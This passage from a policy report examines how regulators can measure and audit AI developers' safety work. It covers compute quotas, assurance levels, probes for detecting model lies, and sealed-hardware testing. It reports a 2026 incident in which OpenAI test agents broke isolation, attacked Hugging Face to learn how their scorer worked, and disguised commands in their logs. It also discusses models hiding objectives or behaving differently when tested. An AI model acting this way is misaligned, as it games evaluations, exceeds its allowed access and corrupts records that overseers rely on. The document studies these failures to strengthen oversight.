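Writing the unmeasured work into the law may not solve the problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why contracts leave such things out, including that an action may be hard to prove to a court or impossible to describe unambiguously. The paper also cites economists who found that parties sometimes leave out terms they could enforce, because enforcing them would distort behaviour that the contract can't control. A legislator could have the same reason to omit a duty that is easy to count.

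### Which safety tasks compete

Nobody seems to have measured c for safety work at an AI developer, so any list of competing tasks is a judgement. Tasks compete most clearly for specialists. A developer may have only a few people who understand both its models and, say, virology. If a rule requires them to run a fixed set of tests before every release, they have less time to look for dangers outside the set. Writing long reports for the regulator also takes up their time. Large test programmes and safety research can also compete for chips.

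Other tasks support each other. Detailed logs of training runs help a developer prove its compute figure, and they also help its engineers find out when a model began to misbehave. Software that runs the required tests automatically can run additional tests with little extra effort. Access controls that keep thieves away from a model also record which employees used it and for what. A regulator worried that checked work will displace unchecked work should prefer requirements like these.

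A developer with a year's notice of a new duty can also hire people to meet it, while one that learns of it a month before a release has to use its existing staff. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that a strong reward for one does not draw effort from the other. Accountants could prepare compute reports from billing records without taking time from safety researchers. Required and open-ended tests are harder to assign to different people, because those who do the required tests well are often needed for the open-ended ones.

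### What happened in schools, hospitals and chip design

From 1996, Chicago's public schools attached consequences to a standardized test. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Brian Jacob used individual pupils' records to compare scores with earlier trends and with those in other large Midwestern cities. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply on the district's test, but younger pupils did no better than before on a state exam that carried no such consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that pupils had gained skills specific to the district's test and were trying harder on it.

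Teachers also moved effort away from science and social studies, where the stakes were low, and schools placed more pupils in special education. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt used suspicious answer patterns in Chicago's data to estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

English hospitals faced similar pressure in the early 2000s, when the government rated them publicly and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reviewed audits, inspections and official statistics in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The share of emergency patients who waited more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. At one eye hospital, however, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments,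 which the target did not cover. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Inspectors also found that about a third of ambulance services had altered recorded response times to meet the eight-minute target.

A shorter wait in an emergency department benefits the patient even if the hospital shortened it only to meet a target. But a higher test score is useful mainly as a sign that the pupil has learned something, and teaching to the test makes it a less reliable sign. Most measures of safety work resemble the test score, because running a dangerous-capability test protects people only if it finds the danger and the developer acts on it.

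Chip makers provide an example that is closer to AI and involves no cheating. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with a data connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the speed of its restricted A100 but cut the connection from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. A year later the government dropped the connection limit and tightened the limits on computing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on one measure that the new rules capped at 2,400. The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which suits it to running trained models.

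The regulator measured the chips accurately every time, but chip designers met the limits while keeping as much of the unmeasured performance as possible. A compute threshold creates the same incentive. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer can plan a training run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and make up the difference through distillation or longer reasoning.

### Counting safety work by its share of compute

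Inspectors can measure compute, so several proposals and pledges have tried to make safety work measurable by setting the share of compute it receives. The most detailed is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. One of its options would require a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

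The AI Futures Project would make developers publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share of their compute, with limited exceptions, because it does not expect a regulator to be able to tell safety research from capability research. A developer that used this compute for capability research would be spending it on results that its competitors could also use. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

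Having to publish safety research may also lead a developer to keep its newest models out of experiments, so as not to reveal how they work, and to meet the quota with research on older or simpler systems. The most useful safety research often studies the newest models. The AI Futures Project recognises this trade-off and would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more from publication. It would also start the quota at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if developers wasted all of it on capability research, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

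A developer may not deliver a promised share of compute if nobody checks. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to a new research team. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

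Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it pledged, the team would have received less than the 20% figure suggests. OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get in any one year, and the 20% was a share of its 2023 compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of what the company had four years later. An inspector could check such a pledge only if it specified the total, the period and the uses that count.

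Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) lists the division of compute among the figures developers should disclose. Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Gan notes that the estimate depends on labels that staff assigned as best they could for that week. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, which Gan also cites, the company plans its compute as a total and not by individual workload, so an auditor would have no regular accounts to check the 6% against.

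Reporters disagreed about what the accompanying 12% figure meant. Soni describes it as the share of AI-conducted research that was devoted to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of any kind. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to safety monitoring, a much narrower activity than safety research.

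The 6%, the 20% and the 25% are also shares of different totals. Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, while the AI Futures Project's floor is a share of all compute. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that still held, 6% of research compute would be about 3.6% of the total, and Anthropic would need about seven times that share to reach the 25% floor.

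### Relabelling and research that serves both purposes

A developer can also reach a quota by relabeling its work. Suppose a developer's research uses 100 units of compute, with 6 going to work that everyone would call safety research, 20 to projects that improve both safety and capability, and 74 to pure capability research. If it counts the mixed projects as capability work, its safety share is 6%. If it counts half of their compute as safety work, the share is 16%, and if it counts all of it, 26%. The developer could therefore go from well below a 25% quota to just above it without changing any of its experiments.

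Soni reports that Anthropic used the cautious convention of counting compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. But that disclosure was voluntary, and a developer facing a fine for missing a quota would have a strong reason to choose another convention. A regulator can set the convention in advance, but the developer still decides which projects to describe as mixed.

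Such projects are common because many safety problems are also defects in the product. The best-known case is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method in 2017, and it later became central to ChatGPT. Better monitoring also improves the product, because a developer that can detect misbehaviour quickly can let its AI agents work longer without supervision.

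A quota for safety work also advances capabilities somewhat. The AI Futures Project's proposal allots 25% of compute to safety and leaves 5% for capability research. For its projections, the project assumes that the safety work would speed up capability research as much as another 5% of compute used on it directly, which would double the effective compute for capability research.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan estimates how much it matters that a regulator doesn't know how much safety research advances capability. The paper's regulator must set constant compute shares before learning how safety research works, and Gan tests its choice under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work doesn't advance capability, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known the truth. Where safety work does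 advance capability, the worst gap is 5.9 points in the main case. The gap arises because a safety quota then causes less delay and loss of services, so a regulator that had known this would have required more safety work. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would remove the whole gap, while knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive would remove none of it. The exercise assumes that the regulator can learn this perfectly and for free, but it still suggests that auditors should try to estimate how much a developer's safety projects improve its products. The AI Futures Project lists such estimates as part of an alternative to publication.

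Compute is also an imperfect measure of what safety research achieves. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute. On these assumptions, doubling the safety share of compute from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by about a fifth, and raising it fivefold to 25% would speed it up by 62%. These are assumptions, not measurements, but under any similar pattern the increase in compute required by the quota would overstate the gain in safety learning.

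The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's scenario, a constant safety share of 14.8% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. A share that starts at 25.8% and later falls to 5% reduces it to 52.1% at the same cost to customers, because knowledge gained early protects against all the later dangers. The AI Futures Project would instead start with a low share and increase it, because nobody has tried to enforce such a quota. The two views are compatible if the trial takes place well before the dangerous period begins.

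A safety quota also does not specify where the compute comes from. If the developer takes it from customers, capability research continues at full speed. Gan finds that taking it from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute once capability research has finished, because they would then lose a lot from any delay. Below that level, the developer should slow its capability research too. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. An inspector who checked only the safety share would not learn whether the compute came from customers or from capability research.

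The American think tank IFP proposes that the government identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and, once developers pass a threshold, offer them incentives to move staff and compute to safety work or to serving customers. This is more flexible than a fixed quota, but officials still have to recognise safety work to reward it, so developers have the same reason to relabel other work as safety work.

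### When the rule applies to only one of two companies

Displacement can also happen between companies. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and another company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this chain as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The developer then decides how safe to make its model, the second company decides how much safety to add, and the two share the revenue.

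The model's simplest version considers safety alone and assumes a safer product earns more. Suppose each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and adding x units costs a company x²/2. Without any rule, each company adds one unit. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the second company to bring the product's safety to at least 1.8. This lowers safety from 2 to 1.8, even though the product was already safer than required. The developer can now add nothing, because the second company will reach 1.8 alone and still earn 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18. The developer then earns 1.8 at no cost, which is better than 1.5.

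Requirements on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 1.2 and the final product 2.4, each company adds 1.2 and earns 2.4 − 0.72 = 1.68. The product is safer and both companies earn more than without rules, because each can rely on the other to do its part. Without rules, neither would invest as much, since each receives only half the revenue from its own effort.

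These figures assume a fixed revenue split, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over it. They also simulate one developer and three companies that adapt its model, accounting for both safety and performance. A requirement on only those three companies made two of the three products less safe than they were without regulation. A requirement on only the developer improved all three slightly, and requirements on both the developer and the companies did better still.

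Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) that a "weak" rule in the model requires no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. The result therefore doesn't apply to every lenient rule. Laufer also stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The model assumes that companies always comply and that everyone can measure safety on a single scale, and both assumptions are most doubtful for the work that is hardest to inspect.

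The AI Act places duties on both AI developers and the companies that use their models, which should help. But a duty that nobody inspects has little force against a company inclined to ignore it. If national authorities regularly checked the companies that use AI models while the AI Office had too few staff to inspect developers' safety work, the law would in practice cover only the companies that use the models. This is a reason to protect the AI Office's budget for inspecting developers.

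### When a poor measure is better than none

Measuring only part of the work can still reduce harm. In the two-task model, suppose one unit of unmeasured effort prevents v times as much harm as one unit of measured effort. When the tasks compete, each extra unit of measured effort displaces c units of unmeasured effort, so a higher reward for measured effort reduces harm as long as v is less than 1/c. If c = 0.5, for example, a higher reward increases harm only when unmeasured effort prevents more than twice as much harm per unit as measured effort. If the tasks are independent or support each other, a higher reward always reduces harm.

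Often each kind of effort achieves little without the other. A developer may find nothing if its staff run many tests carelessly or very few carefully. Suppose safety depends on a × b, again with c = 0.5. With no reward, the developer does only unmeasured work and the product is zero. The product rises to 0.44 at a reward of 1, peaks at 0.5 at a reward of 1.25, then falls to 0.44 at 1.5 and to zero at 2. In this case, a moderate penalty for missing tests is better than no penalty, but a severe one is not.

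A measure also does less damage when a developer has no motive of its own to work on safety. Such a developer would not have done any unmeasured safety work anyway, so whatever the regulator can make it do is a gain. The loss falls on conscientious developers, whose staff must run required tests instead of doing more useful work. A regulator could limit that loss by accepting a different test if the developer can show that it covers the same danger, although an inspector would then have to judge the substitute.

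English hospitals provide some evidence that a crude target can work well. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same strict waiting-time regime. It found that the targets shortened waits without drawing effort away from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health when they left hospital. This suggests that displacing other care was not the targets' main effect, though a study of averages can miss serious harm in one place, such as the eye hospital.

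How the regulator publishes a measure also affects how much developers manipulate it. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) extends Holmström and Milgrom's approach to a rating agency that sees a noisy indicator of quality. The rated company can improve the indicator through real work or through window dressing, which raises only the score. Under certain conditions, the best rating reports part of the range exactly and groups together all the results at one end. Which end depends on how informative the results there are about real work compared with window dressing. For example, if the highest safety scores came mostly from window dressing, a regulator might do better to publish exact scores only up to a certain level and report anything higher as a pass, so that developers gained nothing from going further.

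The unit a regulator counts matters as much as the form of publication. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Finke compares companies by the share of their publications that concern safety, and says the measure's main weakness is that it counts every publication equally. This does no harm in a rough outside comparison, but if a regulator rewarded a higher share, a developer could raise its share by dividing one safety study into five short posts.

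A regulator can find out whether a measure is displacing other work by keeping a second measure that carries no penalty. Jacob could see that some of Chicago's gains were specific to one test only because the state had given pupils another. An AI regulator could have its own evaluators run a few tests that are not required and compare the results with those of the required tests over several years. If developers keep improving on the required tests but not on the others, the regulator should lower the penalties tied to the required tests or change which tests it requires.

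## Inspecting safety work directly

Whether safety work is worth inspecting depends mostly on how often inspectors recognise poor work. In the invented budget, a detection rate of 30% justified some inspections and a rate below 10% justified none. Nobody has measured the real rate, but it must depend on what inspectors are allowed to see, how long they have and who pays them.

### What an inspector looks at

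An inspector can examine a developer's tests, safeguards, security and decision records, and interview its staff. The inspector checks which dangers the tests covered and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, then repeats a sample of the tests to see whether the results hold. The inspector also runs the model with its safeguards off to see what it can do, then turns them on and tries to get around them. To check security, the inspector compares the list of people who can copy the model with the list of those who need to, and may hire specialists to attempt a break-in. The inspector reads release checklists and meeting notes to find out whether anyone raised a concern and what managers did about it, and interviews staff to learn whether they follow the written procedure.

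These sources are most useful together. Suppose a developer's policy forbids releasing a model until its biosecurity team has approved it. The checklist has the team's signature, dated the day before release. The computer logs show that the team received the final version that afternoon, and a team member says in an interview that they had tested an earlier one. The checklist alone would have suggested that the developer followed its policy.

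Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* against judging a company by one part of its work, and they want auditors to examine companies as well as models. Auditors would learn little about a developer from a careful test of its public model if staff used a more capable version internally with the safeguards off.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

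| Level | Length and rough cost | Access added | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an online interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Available |
| 2. Moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, compute records, decision records, and interviews across teams | Early to mid-2026 |
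| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, internal messages about safety, and authority to examine any system or decision | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Auditors largely take the company's word for the rest, so they will miss anything it conceals and any difference between its documents and what its staff do.

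At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose negligence and selective reporting of favourable results, but not sophisticated fraud, because the auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If most poor safety work comes from haste rather than fraud, which seems likely, level 2 would catch much of it.

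Level 3 auditors can follow any lead and watch the company make major decisions. They should detect most concealment, including large undeclared training runs. However, someone who believed the company would take every opportunity to cheat still would not rely on the auditors' conclusions when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is for that situation. It should withstand deception by a well-funded company or state, and might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

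Brundage and colleagues state in their summary that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Later in the paper, they describe only level 4 as infeasible and call level 3 at least "very difficult". Their dates for both levels assume that large investments begin soon. For now, they recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain, strengthen the case for inspecting safety work. The invented budget assumes that a level 2 audit costs €5 million, in which case inspecting safety work takes priority over inspecting compute when neglecting safety work does about 15.8 times as much harm as a false compute report. If the audit costs €1 million and detects as many violations, that threshold falls to about 3.2 times.

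### What can replace access to a model

Developers are reluctant to give auditors access to a model's internals because they fear losing trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor and varied how much of the audited model it could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was.

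One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

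Another task was to catch a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 small classifiers, a probe that saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

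The last task was to detect lies told by four openly available language models. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, which scored 0.90. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98.

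A regulator could use results like these when negotiating access with a developer. To detect lies, it could accept access to a single layer and let the developer keep the rest secret. To measure fairness, it could accept more queries instead of internal access. But if it suspects that the developer is substituting answers, no number of queries will help. A rule that required the same access for every audit would demand too much for some and too little for others.

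The lie detectors were much worse at recognising unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and extra training data sometimes lowered the score on those other kinds. The study used small classifiers and a standard collection of lies, so its figures can't be applied directly to an audit of a leading developer. It also didn't examine company records or interviews, which an inspector would need to judge how carefully people had worked.

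### What behavioural tests cannot rule out

Most model evaluations are behavioural, meaning they rely only on what the model does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such tests can't support some of the claims regulators want developers to prove.

Their argument begins with a review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They conclude that these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will resist tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. This premise is open to dispute, because they checked only four of the 21 against the original text and acknowledge that a developer may be able to comply with the letter of a law through paperwork. If a law requires only that the developer run tests and document them, an inspector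 can verify that it did so. In that case, the argument applies to anyone who treats those documents as proof that the model is safe.

The central premise is that a model that hides a property during a test produces the same results as a model that never had it. This is a practical concern because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A defender of behavioural tests can reply that concealment may be imperfect, and that varied tests make a slip more likely. Aviation regulators also rely on tests that give probabilities rather than certainty. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, whereas nobody knows the corresponding limits for advanced AI. Their answer is persuasive for hidden objectives. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

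The remaining premise is that outside evaluators rarely have more than behavioural access. Seth and Sankarapu based this on the voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025. They argue that widening those agreements would not solve the problem, because more access of the same kind produces more behavioural evidence, and even full access to a model's internals does not make them easy to interpret.

One proposal is a voluntary trial in which developers use three kinds of evidence from inside a model to support a specific claim, for example that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe would have to recognise the relevant requests from the model's internal activity. The developer would disable parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusals, and compare the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would then reproduce the results.

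Critics could object that this replaces one unreliable kind of evidence with another. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection, and hope that agreement between three methods will give more confidence than any one of them. However, they would require the probe to score at least 0.95 on concealment that was not in its training data, and the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested on unfamiliar lies averaged only 0.67.

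If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu would have lawmakers ask developers to prove less. Lawmakers should probably do this already for hidden objectives. An inspector can't show that a model has no hidden objective, but can check whether the developer limits what the model can do and whether those limits hold under attack.

### How many pieces of work to check

An inspector who can't examine all of a developer's safety work can check a random sample. Let q be the share of work items that are deficient and d, as before, the detection rate. Each check then finds a problem with probability q × d, and n checks find at least one with probability

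1 − (1 − q × d)^n.

For a 95% chance of finding at least one problem, the inspector needs the following number of checks.

| Deficient share of work | Detection rate | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 10% | 30% | 99 |
| 1% | 30% | 998 |

As with deterrence, raising the detection rate reduces the number of checks needed almost proportionally. If 10% of the work is deficient, raising the rate from 30% to 90% would cut the number of checks the inspector needs from 99 to 32.

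A sample can reveal widespread carelessness, but it will probably miss a single serious failure. If one of 300 tests is deficient, 29 random checks have less than a 10% chance of including it, however important it is. Inspectors should therefore check all the most important safety work, such as the final tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and sample only the rest.

False alarms limit what an inspector can conclude from one finding. If each check has a 10% chance of a false alarm, an inspector who runs 29 checks on a developer with no deficient work has a 95% chance of at least one finding.

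### Asking staff to explain their work

It is difficult to judge whether research was good, but easier to find out whether the people responsible for it understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing their understanding. An approval from someone who doesn't understand the code gives little assurance, and the paper cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

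The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it before telling the team. They would then call the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. Staff could use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person would have to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main choices. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often don't know.

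If the team failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues would forbid the company to punish individuals, so that staff have less reason to bluff.

They calculate that if 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits per quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The calculation leaves out gaps in understanding that the auditors don't notice. If staff poorly understood 25% of the work and the auditors recognised only half of those cases, 17 audits would have a 90% chance of finding one, and it would take 35 audits to reach 99%. If the auditors recognised only 30% of the cases, 17 audits would have a 73% chance, and it would take 60 to reach 99%.

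Mistaken failures could be a bigger problem, because each one stops a release. If auditors wrongly failed 5% of the teams that understood their work, a company with no gaps would have a 58% chance of at least one failure per quarter. The company could appeal, but the pause would remain in force during the appeal. A second meeting would reduce such errors, but Bodkin and colleagues discourage it because the team would have had time to study.

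The evidence that human attention is declining comes from code reviews in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces throughout this period, so they seem to be reviewing less closely rather than less often. Companies may work differently on their private code.

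No company has tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading rules as immature. They suggest a trial in which a failure would not restrict development. The trial could also measure the audit's error rates, for instance by having two groups of auditors examine the same team separately. But a pass would show only that the team understood its work, and a team could knowingly run a weak test.

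### Running tests in sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed environment whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues use such environments for confidential tests of the kind the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, in which neither the developer nor the auditor sees what the other supplies. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with a digital signature that ties the score to that exact model and test. Customers can later confirm that they are using the model that received the score.

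In the sealed prototype, processing 100,000 tokens with a small version of Llama 3.1 cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary AI chip. Most of the difference came from running the sealed environment on general-purpose processors. The sealing itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a total overhead of about five times with AI chips that support sealing.

Hardware limits would be a bigger obstacle than cost, even at the prototype's prices. A test that used 100 million tokens would cost $5,800, a small fraction of the price of a level 1 audit, but it would take one machine about 20 months, compared with less than six days on the ordinary chip. The auditor could divide the work among many machines, but a leading model doesn't fit on one chip, and the sealed hardware available to the researchers could not spread a model across several chips.

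Sealed tests would prevent a developer from substituting another model, changing the score or seeing the questions in advance. They would also make it easier to agree on access. But they can't show whether the auditor chose good questions or tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so they would raise the detection rate for false results much more than for careless tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

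An evaluator who works inside a company can see tests while staff are still designing them. The companies had allowed some access of this kind before they publicly promised it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which the non-profit evaluator examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. A specialist in attacking safeguards also spent about three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

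In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. That month, Anthropic also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting company. By October, Reuters was reporting a fight over what the independent reviews would make public. Goyal and colleagues, who cite both the partnership and the Reuters report, describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

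Embedded evaluators learn how a company works and where problems are likely to be, which should raise their detection rate. They may also come to see the staff as colleagues. Rotating the evaluators would help, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend for their auditors, although each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company can limit what evaluators see or end their access.

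Level 3 requires access to the whole laboratory, so an inspector could examine any system, record or decision without asking for permission each time. This would cost more than a level 2 audit, and whether it was worth the money would depend on how much the developer could gain by neglecting safety work. Suppose the audit costs €1 million and detects 30% of violations, the whole-laboratory inspection costs €5 million and detects 80%, and the fine is €100 million. If the developer compares its gain only with the expected fine, the audit would deter violations that gain it less than €30 million, and the inspection would deter those that gain it less than €80 million. The extra €4 million would therefore improve deterrence only for violations that gain the developer between €30 million and €80 million.

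| Developer's gain from neglect | Cost of deterrence with level 2 audits | Cost of deterrence with whole-laboratory inspections |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €0.33 million | €0.63 million |
| €50 million | Not possible | €3.1 million |

The cheaper audit is the better choice for the smaller gain, but it can't deter a developer who stands to make the larger one, because the expected fine is never more than €30 million. A regulator should therefore consider whole-laboratory inspections for the few developers with the most to gain, whose neglect would probably also do the most harm.

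### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

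Much of what the investigators found concerned the quality of OpenAI's test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of errors in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. An inspector who saw only the agents' scores would not have learned that some tasks were impossible or that the agents could communicate.

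The agents also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had disguised at least one command so that the record showed a different one. All the cases were minor, but they mean an inspector can't fully trust the logs of an AI system even if the developer is honest. Recording a copy of each command somewhere the agents can't reach would help.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted that the data was incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also let them use about $400,000 worth of its computing services for free, but a public inspector would need a budget for this.

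OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators had seven agreed questions, which did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the main model involved. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

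The investigation shows that three skilled outsiders can learn a great deal in six days when the company cooperates. But they already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. An inspector on a routine visit would know neither, and would probably find much less.

### Who pays the auditor

Even an unpaid auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have provided access and computing credits. In its report on OpenAI, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

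The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from another experiment in Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

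For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid more for accurate ones. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed.

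An AI regulator could copy much of this system. It could charge every developer a fee, use the money to pay auditors and assign them at random. Brundage and colleagues already require that someone other than the audited company pay level 3 auditors. Random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat because few organisations are qualified to audit advanced AI. It would also be harder to check the auditors' work. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a safety test was thorough. The regulator should therefore concentrate its rechecks on facts, such as whether the auditor repeated the tests listed in its report.

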